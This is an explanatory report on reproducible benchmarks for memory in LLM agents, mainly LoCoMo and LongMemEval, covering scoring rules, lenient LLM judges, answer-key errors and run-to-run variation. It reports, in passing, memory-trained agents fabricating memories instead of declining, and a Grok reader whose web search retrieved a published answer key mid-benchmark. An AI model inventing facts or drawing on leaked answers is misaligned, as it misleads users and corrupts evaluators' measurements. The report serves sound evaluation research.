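# Reproducible benchmarks for memory and continuity in LLM agents

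## What a memory or continuity benchmark measures, and what makes it reproducible

A memory benchmark is a standard test of how well an agent keeps information from one session and uses it in a later one. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) that acts through tools over several steps, together with the software around it. The model alone carries nothing between sessions, because it works from its context window, the text it receives with each request, and that text is gone when the session ends. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that rediscovers the layout of the same codebase every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

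Developers therefore add a memory system, the part of an agent that stores information from earlier sessions and returns it later. Its write path turns experience into stored records, and its read path fetches records for use. Du describes the two as a loop. At each step the agent chooses an action from the new input, its goals and whatever the read path returns. An update function U then turns the old memory M into a new one: M′ = U(M, input, action, feedback). Besides appending records, U usually summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. Because later actions depend on M′, one bad record can lead to bad actions many sessions later.

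### One fact on its way through memory

Suppose a user tells an agent in March that she is a school nurse. In June, during a conversation about train times, she mentions that she has started work as a hospital nurse. In September, she asks the agent to fill in the occupation field of an insurance form. The correct entry is "hospital nurse", but the agent can lose that information at several points between the June conversation and completing the form.

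A memory system may never write a fact down. Many systems have a language model condense each conversation into notes, and a remark about a job can easily drop out of notes about trains. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for locating faults in memory systems, gives a subtler example in which "deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts" and the severity is lost. Repeated summarising makes this worse because each round discards rare details. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) measured the loss by storing 48 synthetic histories in several formats and asking 160 questions about each, then supplying the right stored record and the original event in turn to see which restored accuracy. For model-written notes, 80% of the shortfall in accuracy arose during writing, while for a system that kept the original text in chunks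 and searched it, 81% arose during retrieval. Both models tested had fewer than ten billion parameters, and a stronger model would presumably leave less out of its notes.

If the June remark does reach the store, the system has to determine what to do with the March record. Supersession is the replacement of an old fact by a newer one, with the old one kept as history or removed. A system may fail to mark "school nurse" as out of date, or it may treat compatible facts as conflicting. If the user had taken hospital shifts on top of her school job, for example, both records should stand. A system may also overwrite a fact with an unrelated one. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a 0.6-billion-parameter model replacing a fact about a user's car with a preference for hiking, while an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family kept the fact about the car.

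Retrieval can also cause errors, because most systems return the records most similar to the query, and an outdated record can be very similar. In one case from *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of memories that are no longer true, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin and then asked a question that assumed they still lived in Seattle. The old Seattle record ranked first and the best Austin record tenth. *SAGE* (2026) also reports retrieval failures in an error analysis. In 36 of 39 wrong answers about updated facts, the system had stored the right record but left it out of the ten it passed to the model.

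Successful retrieval does not guarantee the right answer either. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave models four short statements, including the newest version of a fact, and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. When the other three statements were unrelated, Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly. When one of those three was replaced with the obsolete version of the fact, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6%, and that of the larger Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. In every new error, the model gave the old value. However, the test facts were invented and the obsolete values often matched real-world knowledge, so the models may have been relying on their training as much as on the old statement. Training would not supply a personal fact such as a user's job. Still, failure to use retrieved evidence seems to matter more as other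 parts of a memory system improve. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) tests whether agents use remembered facts when they call tools. With stronger memory systems, a larger share of errors came from agents ignoring evidence they had retrieved, although failed retrieval remained the most common error.

### Three meanings of continuity

Some benchmarks claim to measure continuity instead of memory, and their authors use the word for at least three properties.

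One kind of continuity is stored state that survives and stays current. *ATANT* (Tanguturi, 2026), a continuity test, defines continuity as a system's ability to carry forward what still matters, update it when circumstances change, and reconstruct it in a form that suits the later occasion. For instance, facts must survive a restart of the program, and the stories of different people in one database must not get mixed up. An agent that writes "hospital nurse" on the form in September has this kind of continuity.

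The agent may still be unable to resume unfinished work. Suppose it was booking five training courses for the nurse when the session broke off after the second. Knowing her job will not stop it from booking those two again. To avoid that, it needs a record of what it has done, what remains, and what it has promised to whom. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) list task ledgers and open commitments separately from remembered facts in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of persistent state. They also stress that some of this state has effects outside the agent, such as a partly completed purchase, and that tidying the memory store does not undo them.

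Continuity can also refer to the agent's own character and commitments. If the agent refuses in March to give the nurse's medical details to her employer but agrees in September, with no new instruction or reason, it may remember everything and still have changed in the way she cares about. Stefano Natangelo's Narrative Continuity Test (2025) describes identity in this sense along five dimensions, though Tanguturi notes that it is a conceptual framework with no implementation or test corpus.

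An agent can have any one of these properties without the others, so a "continuity score" means little unless readers know which property was tested.

### The parts of a benchmark

Tasks in a memory benchmark usually give the agent some history, followed by questions or jobs that depend on it. A harness is the program that feeds the tasks to a system, records what it does and scores it. Because memory systems have different interfaces, each one needs an adapter, a small program that connects it to the harness. MemFail's adapter has only three functions, which store a conversation, return the k most relevant records for a query, and list everything in the store. The test needs only the first two. Garg and colleagues use the third to check whether a missing fact ever reached the store.

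The gold answer is the answer, fact or end state that the benchmark's key counts as correct, here "hospital nurse". A scoring rule compares it with what the system produced. The main kinds are these:

- Exact match gives 1 if the output equals the gold answer, usually after removing capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. A looser variant, substring match, accepts any output that contains the gold answer.
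- Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the output's words that occur in the gold answer) and recall (the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the output).
- Recall at k is the share of the needed records that appear among the first k retrieved; it ignores the final answer.
- An end-state check inspects the world after the agent has acted, in this case the occupation field of the saved form.
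- An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether the output is correct.

The choice of scoring method matters even for a two-word answer. If the gold answer is "hospital nurse", exact match gives the correct output "She now works as a hospital nurse" a score of 0. Token F1 drops the article and finds both gold words among the remaining six, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5. The outdated answer "school nurse" also gets 0.5, because precision and recall are both 1/2. Poikarayil and colleagues found that substring match rejected "goalie" where the key had "goaltender", and accepted the obsolete "rugby union" because it contains the current answer, "rugby". An LLM judge handles paraphrase better but has biases. Ding and colleagues list several, including sensitivity to the order of the answers, a preference for long answers, and a preference for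 the judge's own output.

A harness also needs testing before anyone trusts its numbers. Goyal and Ray checked that scores fell when they removed the memory, recovered when they supplied the correct evidence, and declined as they corrupted the store. Removing the memory is a negative control, a condition in which the claimed effect should be absent. These checks exposed four bugs before the main experiments began. They also used random codes as answers so no model could know them from training.

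### Re-scoring, rerunning and replication

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to computing papers whose results others have confirmed. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines repeatability as researchers repeating their own result, reproducibility as an independent group obtaining it with the authors' materials, and replicability as an independent group obtaining it with materials it built itself. But ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains, so older papers use the words the other way round. It is safer to use plainer terms, with "re-scoring" for recomputing the scores from saved outputs, "rerunning" for running the system again, and "replication" for testing the claim with new data or a new implementation.

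Re-scoring needs only the saved outputs, the gold answers and the scoring code. If the benchmark uses a deterministic metric, meaning fixed code that always gives the same output the same score, re-scoring reproduces the result exactly. With an LLM judge, the result may change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark, judging identical answers a second time moved the total by about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. The judge in *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual lists, was steadier. Its totals over five re-scorings differed by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but between 10% and 14% of the individual items did not get the same score every time. A judged total can therefore be fairly dependable even if the verdict on any one question is not, which matters when studying particular failures.

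Rerunning is much more demanding because it requires the system, its settings and the same models. Depending on an API makes this harder, since the company that hosts a model can change or withdraw it. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 published studies that used OpenAI models and came with code and data. Only five could be run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results. The other 13 failed because their materials were incomplete or unusable, before any change in a model could matter. Benchmark papers are often no better documented. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026), a small pilot audit of twelve papers, found that none of the eight about agents fully specified the software environment of its tests.

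A result can be rerun successfully and still fail to replicate, because it may depend on one dataset. Poikarayil and colleagues found, on a history of 455 statements, that accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as they let the retriever return more text. They then tried a different history of 2,310 statements, and accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. This is a modest replication, by the same team and within the same benchmark, but it shows that the drop was not unique to the shorter history, which rerunning the first test could not have shown.

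### Why a stable scoring rule is not enough

A deterministic metric always gives the same output the same score, but an agent may produce different outputs from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software faults with fixed tests for checking repairs. The success rate varied between identical runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, did not remove the variation. One reason, explained in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), is that a server may process the same request alongside different ones each time. Small differences early in a run then grew into different strategies.

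If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 (1.5 × √2), so a two-point lead on a leaderboard could easily be luck. Variation in the judge adds to the spread. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 full runs of one 95-task configuration, where both the agent and the LLM judge could vary.

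Repeated scores can agree closely even when the agent behaved differently each time, because a pass-or-fail test can give the same mark to very different behaviour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its own results show that the scorer is stable, but not whether the agent did the same thing twice. Results vary less in some set-ups. Goyal and Ray, who ran fixed models on their own machines and asked for short answers, found that repeated readings of the same memory differed by only 0.0016. But when a model writes the notes, a full rerun has to include writing them again, so the second run may well answer questions from different notes.

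A score can be the same on every run and still be wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is named after, and repetition cannot establish it. The substring rule, for example, will wrongly accept "rugby union" on every run. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, reached the same conclusion using a task in which eight model variants inferred the structure of prompts. When their answers were checked against correct annotations, consistency did not indicate accuracy. A memory score can fail to reflect an agent's memory in several ways. The agent may answer correctly from the wrong record, or answer "hospital nurse" when asked directly and still put "school nurse" on the form.

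### Which benchmarks the field relies on

These questions matter more because developers don't test each system on many benchmarks, so that the faults of one could cancel those of another. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers had evaluated 52 memory systems dating from early 2023 to April 2026. It counted 76 benchmark uses, each a pairing of one system with one benchmark. LoCoMo, a set of ten long dialogues with 1,986 questions, accounts for 29 of the uses (38%), and LongMemEval, with 500 questions about long chat histories, accounts for 18 (24%). More than half of the 52 systems have a LoCoMo result, including all nine from 2026.

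The choice of benchmark determines what developers learn. LongMemEval has a category of questions about facts that changed between sessions. *Supersede* (2026) points out that LoCoMo does not label such questions separately, so a developer who reports only LoCoMo has no separate score for updates such as the nurse's change of job. None of the 52 systems surveyed by Huang and colleagues had a reported test of carrying out tasks, so the published results don't cover work such as the insurance form. The survey somewhat exaggerates this gap because it included only systems with a result on a memory benchmark, which excluded those tested purely on tasks. Half of the 52 systems were tested on a single benchmark, with no measurement of speed or cost. Any fault in LoCoMo's scoring rule or answer key would also affect the published evidence for 29 of the 52.

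## LoCoMo: how the scoring rule and the answer key shape the result

Adyasha Maharana and colleagues published LoCoMo in 2024 to test whether language models can follow a very long conversation. They gave pairs of language models personas and timelines of life events, then had them chat over many sessions, sometimes sharing pictures. Human annotators checked the dialogues for consistency, according to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026). The first release had 50 conversations. Maharana wrote on GitHub, as adymaharana, that the team kept only the longest for the final version. *AMA* (2026) reports that the remaining ten average 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens (the word fragments that models read), which would fill roughly 40 pages of a paperback.

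Some papers still confuse the two releases. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes 50 conversations with about 200 questions each. That would make some 10,000 questions, and the current file has 1,986, so a reader cannot be sure which data the researchers used. The 1,986 fall into five numbered categories:

| Category | Usual name | Questions | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
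| 1 | Multi-hop | 282 | Facts from several places, combined |
| 2 | Temporal | 321 | Dates and durations |
| 3 | Open-domain | 96 | An inference from hints or general knowledge |
| 4 | Single-hop | 841 | A fact from one place |
| 5 | Adversarial | 446 | Something the conversation does not contain, so the system should decline to answer |

Citing LoCoMo's question categories by number is safer than citing them by name. Tanguturi (2026), in *ATANT v1.1*, sorted the questions by their opening words and called category 1 "single-hop" and category 4 "narrative comprehension".

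Some questions test more than memory. One in category 3 asks what John's financial status might be, and the gold answer is "Middle-class or wealthy". The only evidence is John's remark that his children have so much while others don't. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, object that a system could store and retrieve this remark perfectly and still get the question wrong. They sell a memory product, but the objection is fair. It applies mostly to category 3, which is only 5% of the benchmark.

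### One question under three scoring rules

LoCoMo originally scored answers by word overlap, mainly token F1. Other developers have since used substring match or an LLM judge. These three rules can disagree completely. One example is the LoCoMo question "What do Jon and Gina both have in common?" Its 11-word gold answer is "They lost their jobs and decided to start their own businesses".

Suppose a system answers "Both got laid off, then set up a company each". This is correct but shares no words with the gold answer, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0. Substring match also rejects it, but an LLM judge should accept it.

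If the system answers "They kept their jobs and decided to start their own businesses", ten of the 11 words match, so precision and recall are both 10/11 and F1 is 0.91, although half of the answer is the opposite of what happened. The table adds two more wrong answers. The judge's verdicts are what one would expect from a competent judge, not test results.

| Answer | Correct? | Token F1 | Substring match | LLM judge |
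|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both got laid off, then set up a company each | Yes | 0 | Reject | Should accept |
| They both went through big changes at work | No, too vague | 0.11 | Reject | May accept |
| They kept their jobs and decided to start their own businesses | No | 0.91 | Reject | Should reject |
| They lost their jobs and decided to start their own businesses in 1890 | No | 0.92 | Accept | Should reject |

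Token F1 gives the only correct answer the lowest score of the four, and substring match accepts only the one with the absurd date. Scores for real answers are rarely this wrong, because systems tend to reuse the conversation's words. But rewarding that reuse is a problem for a memory benchmark, because it gives a system that copies out the transcript an advantage over one that has understood it and stored a short note. Tanguturi makes this complaint about substring match in category 4, where many gold answers are long paraphrases that a correct answer is unlikely to repeat word for word.

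### What LLM judges let through

The main argument for LLM judges is that correct answers can be paraphrased, and some questions have no fixed answer to match. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) extends LoCoMo with questions that share no wording with the memory they depend on. In an example from Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), a user mentions adopting a rescue dog and later asks what kind of pet food to buy. A good answer could take hundreds of forms, so *Locomo-Plus* relies on LLM judges that are given the relevant evidence.

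The main argument against LLM judges is that they are too generous. In *MEMLENS*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this on their own benchmark, which tests memory of conversations with pictures. Many of its questions have a closed-form answer, such as a number, a date or "yes", that fixed code can check. An LLM judge had already marked 12,234 answers to these questions from 34 systems, and the team re-marked them by rule. The judge had accepted a wrong answer on 5.4% of the items and rejected a right one on 1.0%. Average accuracy was 42.3% according to the judge and 37.8% according to the rules.

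Those percentages are shares of all the answers. About 62% of the answers were wrong under the rules, so the judge marked roughly 9% of the wrong ones correct. It did this most often on questions that asked for events in order (12.6% of items) and much less often on arithmetic (1.4%).

The rules may have caused some of these disagreements. Three systems dropped out of the top ten when Ren and colleagues switched from the judge to the rules, and all three surrounded their answers with long justifications, which strict code can easily misread. But the judge was also lenient compared with human annotators. On 484 answers that three people had discussed until they agreed, it was too generous 29 times and too harsh twice. Ren and colleagues stress that the top five systems were the same under both methods. The rankings differed more further down, and across all 34 systems the correlation between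 them was 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order.

Penfield Labs tested the judge on LoCoMo itself, using deliberately wrong answers to the 1,540 questions in categories 1 to 4. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, with the judge prompts from published evaluations. It rejected about 89% of answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of answers that stayed on topic and left out every detail, like the "big changes at work" answer above. Memory systems often find the right conversation but miss the fact in it, and the judge hides this weakness by marking many such answers correct. The result doesn't mean that published scores are 63% too high, because real systems do not answer every question so vaguely.

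The judge's instructions also affect the score. Many developers compare their results with the LoCoMo scores of Mem0, a company that sells a memory system of the same name. According to *LoCoMo*, a results page from Hebb Mind, which develops a rival system, Mem0's judge prompt allows an answer to pass with one correct item if the gold answer is a list, and a date to pass if it falls within 14 days of the right one. Hebb Mind's own judge requires every item on a list, or all but one, but both companies report the result as accuracy on LoCoMo.

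### The refusal questions

Category 5 needs its own scoring rule because the correct response is to decline, and 444 of its 446 questions have an empty gold answer. LoCoMo's original scorer has a separate rule for refusals. EvalScope's documentation, *LoCoMo*, confirms that this current harness uses the same rule alongside F1, without an LLM judge.

Tanguturi reports a bug in a different harness, run_locomo_benchmark.py in Mem0's code. The function that compares an answer with the key returns "false" if either one is empty. A system that correctly declines to answer therefore gets the same zero as a system that makes something up. If all 1,986 questions count, even a perfect system can score no more than 1,542/1,986, or 77.6%.

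This file is Mem0's, although Tanguturi calls it LoCoMo's reference implementation, so the bug should not be blamed on LoCoMo. The evidence for the bug is Tanguturi's own reading of the file on 10 April 2026. Tanguturi wrote a five-line fix, which Mem0 had not accepted when the paper came out. The bug does not lower Mem0's published scores, which leave out category 5, but it affects anyone who runs the file on the full dataset. The bug doesn't justify Tanguturi's broader claim that published scores for category 5 fail to measure refusal, since a harness with a working refusal rule can measure it.

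AutoMem is another memory system, and its developers found the opposite fault in their own harness, which gave full marks to every answer in category 5. It also looked for dates in the questions instead of the answers. Correcting the date error raised AutoMem's score on temporal questions from 22.2% to 92.06% with no change to the memory system.

Errors like these can outweigh any real difference between systems. Take an invented system that answers 60% of categories 1 to 4 correctly (924 of 1,540) and declines properly on 80% of category 5 (357 of 446). Its overall score depends on how the harness treats the refusals:

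| Treatment of category 5 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Score it correctly | 1,281 / 1,986 | 64.5% |
| Leave it out | 924 / 1,540 | 60.0% |
| Mark every answer wrong | 924 / 1,986 | 46.5% |
| Mark every answer right | 1,370 / 1,986 | 69.0% |
| Add correct refusals to the total but leave their questions out of the denominator | 1,281 / 1,540 | 83.2% |

Most papers now leave out category 5, including *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) and *RL-Guided Temporal Localization*. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* excludes it because most of the systems it compares do not support refusal, and because spotting an unanswerable question is a different skill from reconstructing a memory. Leaving the category out makes scores easier to compare. Hebb Mind, for instance, scores 77.0% on all five categories but 73.8% on the first four, and it presents the lower figure for comparison with Mem0's.

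But a benchmark without refusal questions cannot show whether a system invents memories, and systems differ greatly in how often they do. On the refusal questions in MEMLENS, Mem0 correctly declined to answer 77% of the time. Five agents whose developers had further trained the underlying model for memory work did so only 9% to 23% of the time. Ren and colleagues suspect that this training rewarded correct answers and never rewarded declining. The set of refusal questions was small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

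### Mem0 against Zep

The treatment of category 5 was part of a public dispute in 2025 between Mem0 and Zep, which sells a competing memory system. Mem0 had published a paper with LoCoMo scores of about 68% for its own best version and 65.99% for Zep. Zep replied in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that Mem0 had misconfigured Zep's system, and that the system scored far higher when configured correctly.

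Zep first reported a score of 84%. In a reply that Tanguturi quotes, Mem0's co-founder objected that both the correct answers and the question total should include only categories 1 to 4. Zep then admitted a calculation error and lowered its score to 75.14%. It did not explain the error, but the last row of the table above shows that counting refusals as correct answers while leaving their questions out of the total can inflate a score by that much or more. Both companies eventually agreed to exclude category 5, which Zep says was unavoidable because the gold answers were missing.

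The remaining nine-point gap between the two scores for Zep came from how each company had connected Zep to the benchmark. According to Zep, Mem0's adapter gave both speakers in a conversation the role of "user", so Zep treated them as one person who kept changing identity. The adapter also wrote the time of each message into the text instead of the field that Zep uses to reason about dates. Mem0 wins by about two points with Mem0's adapter, and Zep wins by about seven with its own. Both figures come from companies with an interest in the result. A fair rerun would need each system's developers to approve its adapter.

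Zep also pointed out that in Mem0's paper, giving the model the whole conversation with no memory system scored about 73%, which was higher than Mem0's score. LoCoMo's conversations fit easily into the context window of any current model, so a high score doesn't show that a system needed its memory. Any LoCoMo result should therefore come with this full-conversation baseline, run on the same model.

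Outsiders have also had trouble reproducing Mem0's scores. Tanguturi lists three such complaints on GitHub, one from May 2025 and two from January 2026. The scores may differ partly because Mem0 now tests its hosted service. According to Mem0's documentation, this service contains proprietary improvements, and users of the open-source version should not expect identical scores. However, one of the January complaints was about the hosted service. Mem0 also allows a margin of one point either way for inconsistent judging, a problem the next section discusses for LongMemEval.

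### Errors in the answer key

Penfield Labs checked the gold answers for categories 1 to 4 against the conversations and found 99 errors in 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. It estimates that a system with perfect memory would score about 93.6%. The errors include these:

- One gold answer names a "Ferrari 488 GTB". The conversation contains only the words "this beauty", with a picture whose caption mentions a red sports car. The model of the car appears only in a search term that someone used to find the picture, which memory systems never see.
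- A speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the key gives the date of the Sunday.
- In 24 questions, the key credits a statement to the wrong speaker.

This audit appears to be the origin of the 6.4% figure that other papers now repeat. Petrov and colleagues give the same number, but they cite a comment on LoCoMo's GitHub page rather than a count of their own. They say they had noticed many of the errors before reading that comment. Zep had also complained in 2025 about wrongly attributed statements and questions that the picture captions could not answer. Several groups have therefore seen these kinds of error, but the total of 99 comes from one audit. Penfield Labs has published the full list with its scripts, so anyone can check it.

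Every system is scored against the same faulty key, so a question that all of them lose lowers every score without changing the ranking. The errors distort a comparison only when they affect systems differently, for example when one system makes the same mistake as the key. Nobody can tell from the total scores how often this happens, but Penfield Labs somewhat overstates the problem when it argues that errors on this scale make small differences between systems impossible to interpret. If developers publish their answers to each question, others can re-score them without the 99 affected questions.

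The ceiling of 93.6% also depends on the judge. Under Mem0's prompt, a system that correctly works out the Saturday still passes, because the key's Sunday is only a day away. A lenient judge can therefore accept some correct answers that the key gets wrong, but it can also accept the system's own errors, so a score above the ceiling would not prove cheating. *Locomo-Plus* still has these problems. According to Penfield Labs, it keeps all 1,540 original questions and the errors in their answer key, and it checks its improved judge only on the new questions.

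### Which stored record counts as a hit

Developers can avoid judges and gold answers by scoring retrieval alone. LoCoMo labels the turns that contain the evidence for each question, so a harness can check whether a system retrieved them. But memory systems rewrite what they store. The nurse's remark in June about her new job might be stored both as the original turn and as a note that reads "user is a hospital nurse". LoCoMo labels only the original turn, so developers have to decide whether retrieving the note counts.

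Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Same Ranking, Different Winner*, compare three possible targets:

- Raw gives credit only for the original turn.
- Canonical gives credit only for the rewritten records that the system made from it.
- Source gives credit for either.

The harness scores with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a system for placing the right records near the top. A right record at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1), and the harness divides the sum by the highest sum possible. Suppose a system returns a list with the note about the nurse first and the original turn seventh. The same list scores 1/log₂(8) = 0.33 under Raw and 1 under Canonical. Under Source, the sum is 1 + 0.33 and the best possible sum is 1 + 0.63, with the two records in first and second place, so the list scores 0.82.

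Panthi and Abdelfattah re-scored saved outputs from Mem0 and from MemoryOS, another memory system, without running either one again. On LoCoMo, counting the first 60 records, the target decided the winner:

| Target | Mem0 | MemoryOS | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.275 | 0.434 | MemoryOS |
| Source | 0.663 | 0.579 | Mem0 |
| Canonical | 0.617 | 0.409 | Mem0 |

On a version of LongMemEval, the pattern was reversed, with Mem0 ahead under Raw and MemoryOS ahead under the other two targets. The ranking also depends on the metric. MemoryOS won on LoCoMo under all three targets when scored by recall at 60, which ignores the order of the records.

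The target can also change how developers build a system. Panthi and Abdelfattah varied how many facts their test system could extract from each turn, and searched the results by keyword. The system scored higher on Raw with a limit of one fact and higher on Source with a limit of five. A developer who followed the Source score would extract more facts and need a larger store.

Counting rewritten notes seems fairer to systems that depend on them, but a note can lose the answer even when it comes from the right turn. Panthi and Abdelfattah collected all 1,902 cases in their own test runs that earned no credit under Raw but did under both other targets. Five language models then judged whether the credited record supported the answer. By majority vote, the record supported it fully in 29.2% of cases, partly in 39.6% and not at all in 31.2%. The models' verdicts agreed well with a human annotator's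 on a sample of 115 cases. None of the 1,902 cases came from Mem0 or MemoryOS, so they are not evidence of which of the two should rank higher.

The final answers don't settle which target is best either. On LoCoMo, Raw was the best predictor of token F1, but that may partly be because F1 gives higher scores to answers that use the conversation's own wording. On LongMemEval, where an LLM judge marks the answers, the other two targets agreed better with the final scores. Panthi and Abdelfattah advise developers to give credit for whatever form of record the system passes to the model in real use and, if that form is a rewritten note, to report the Raw score beside it as a stricter minimum. None of the 11 papers they checked stated which form it counted.

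## LongMemEval: what happens when the same test is run and judged again

LoCoMo's conversations are short enough for a current model to read in full. Di Wu and colleagues released LongMemEval in 2024 to test memory over longer histories, in which one user talks to an assistant about many unrelated subjects. Most papers use LongMemEval-S, a version with 500 questions. Each question has its own history of roughly 40 to 60 dated sessions, or about 115,000 tokens.

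One question is "How many different doctors did I visit?" The accompanying history has 45 sessions and about 78,000 words. In three of them, the user mentions a primary care physician, an ear, nose and throat specialist, and a dermatologist. To answer "three", an agent has to find all three sessions, count the ear, nose and throat specialist once although the name comes up twice, and ignore a colonoscopy that the user was only considering.

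| Type | Questions | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Single-session, user | 64 | A fact the user stated |
| Single-session, assistant | 56 | Something the assistant said |
| Single-session, preference | 30 | A reply that suits the user's tastes |
| Multi-session | 121 | Facts from several sessions, combined |
| Temporal reasoning | 127 | Dates, durations and order |
| Knowledge update | 72 | The current version of a fact that changed |
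| Abstention | 30 | Something the history does not contain, so the system should decline |

An LLM judge marks every answer. The official judge is gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a snapshot (a fixed, dated version) of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and most question types have their own judging prompt. In two small checks, LLM judges agreed closely with a human, who in both cases was one of the system's developers. In *LEDGER* (2026), the official judge agreed with the human on 59 of 60 answers. *APDMem* (2026) reports agreement on 119 of 120, but with the newer GPT-4.1-mini as judge.

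LongMemEval-S is less demanding than the length of its histories suggests. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) found in *From Recall to Forgetting* that 85% of LongMemEval's questions need evidence from no more than two sessions, and that facts change at most twice before the question. They also object that ordinary accuracy does not account for the use of outdated facts. Their own benchmark, Memora, lists the facts an answer must include and the obsolete ones it must leave out. The score is the share of required facts the answer includes, minus a penalty. The penalty is the share of listed obsolete facts the answer includes, multiplied by the fraction of all listed facts that are obsolete. An answer that includes both of two required facts and the only listed obsolete fact scores 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 0.67.

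### Two passes and a second judging

Mem0 allows a one-point margin for inconsistent judging on LoCoMo. On LongMemEval-S, one point is five questions, and the leading systems are closer together than that. The most detailed evidence of how much a score varies between runs comes from the developer of one of these systems, Archivist. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) split the work so that only the answering step uses a language model. Fixed code searches the history and puts up to 16 sessions into a "packet", adding an index of dates and candidate facts for about half the questions. A model called the reader then answers from the packet. Because the packets stay the same, any variation must come from the reader or the judge.

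With Claude Opus 5 as the reader, Archivist answered 479 of the 500 questions correctly on one pass and 475 on another. The verdicts differed on eight questions, six of them correct only on the 479 pass and two only on the 475 pass. Chanhnourack then had GPT-4o judge the answers from the 479 pass again. Although the text was identical, three verdicts changed, two to incorrect and one to correct, which brought the total to 478.

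The judge's inconsistency seems to be concentrated in a few borderline answers. In the second version of the audit, from October 2026, Chanhnourack had GPT-4o judge each of the 72 knowledge-update answers from each pass three times under each of two prompts. Each of the 144 answers got the same verdict all three times under a given prompt. But one that had passed a month earlier now failed all three times, and it answered a question whose verdict had also changed in the first re-judging.

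Replacing the judge made a bigger difference. GLM-5.3, a model from another company, agreed with GPT-4o on 493 of the 500 answers in each pass, but it gave both passes a score of 472. Most of the disagreements in the first pass were about abstention questions. In some cases, Opus had corrected a false assumption in the question and then answered the corrected version. GPT-4o counted this as declining to answer, but GLM-5.3 did not. Which reader scores higher can also depend on how the 30 abstention questions are judged. GPT-4o put Opus ahead of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, by 479 to 474. Claude Sonnet 5.5 put Sol ahead by 471 to 469, because it accepted 26 of Sol's responses to the abstention questions and only 20 of Opus's.

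*Agent Memory as Recommendation* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) measured the reader and the judge separately on LongMemEval. Judging identical answers again gave the same verdict 99.9% of the time. Sending identical input to the reader on a second machine gave the same verdict only 85.6% of the time with Qwen3-32B and 95.7% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of the variation therefore came from the reader, and re-judging saved answers without generating new ones will miss it. Opus was much steadier in Chanhnourack's audit, presumably because nearly all the questions were easy for it.

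### The reader behind the score

Chanhnourack also gave the same packets to other readers:

| Reader | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 479 and 475 |
| Grok 4.6, high effort | 476 and 474 |
| GLM-5.3 | 471 |
| Kimi K3 | 465 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 455 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 436 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 93 |

The packets contained every session with evidence for 462 of the 470 answerable questions, so the memory system had retrieved almost all the evidence needed even when the reader was Nemotron, which scored 93. That low score may reflect a fault in how the model was served, since Nemotron also did badly on short packets. But even without Nemotron, the readers' scores differ by up to 43 questions, far more than the gap between the leading memory systems.

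The readers did not all run under the same conditions, so the table is not a clean comparison of models. Some had tools, and when Chanhnourack ran Grok at maximum effort with tools on, one of its web searches returned a public discussion that quoted the expected answer. Excluding every case in which Grok looked outside its prompt did not change the overall result, but a benchmark with a public answer key should be run with tools off or have its logs checked.

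*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reader for every memory system. Its content differs from LongMemEval's, with 451 questions about websites that an agent has used before and up to 115 million tokens of history. The memory system returns evidence, the harness cuts it to 200,000 tokens, and the reader answers from it. Fixed code marks structured answers by string matching, and an LLM judge marks only the free-form ones. These choices make scores easier to compare, though a memory system may still have an advantage if its notes suit the chosen reader. Chanhnourack says that Archivist's index was tuned to Grok.

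### A repair that broke more than it fixed

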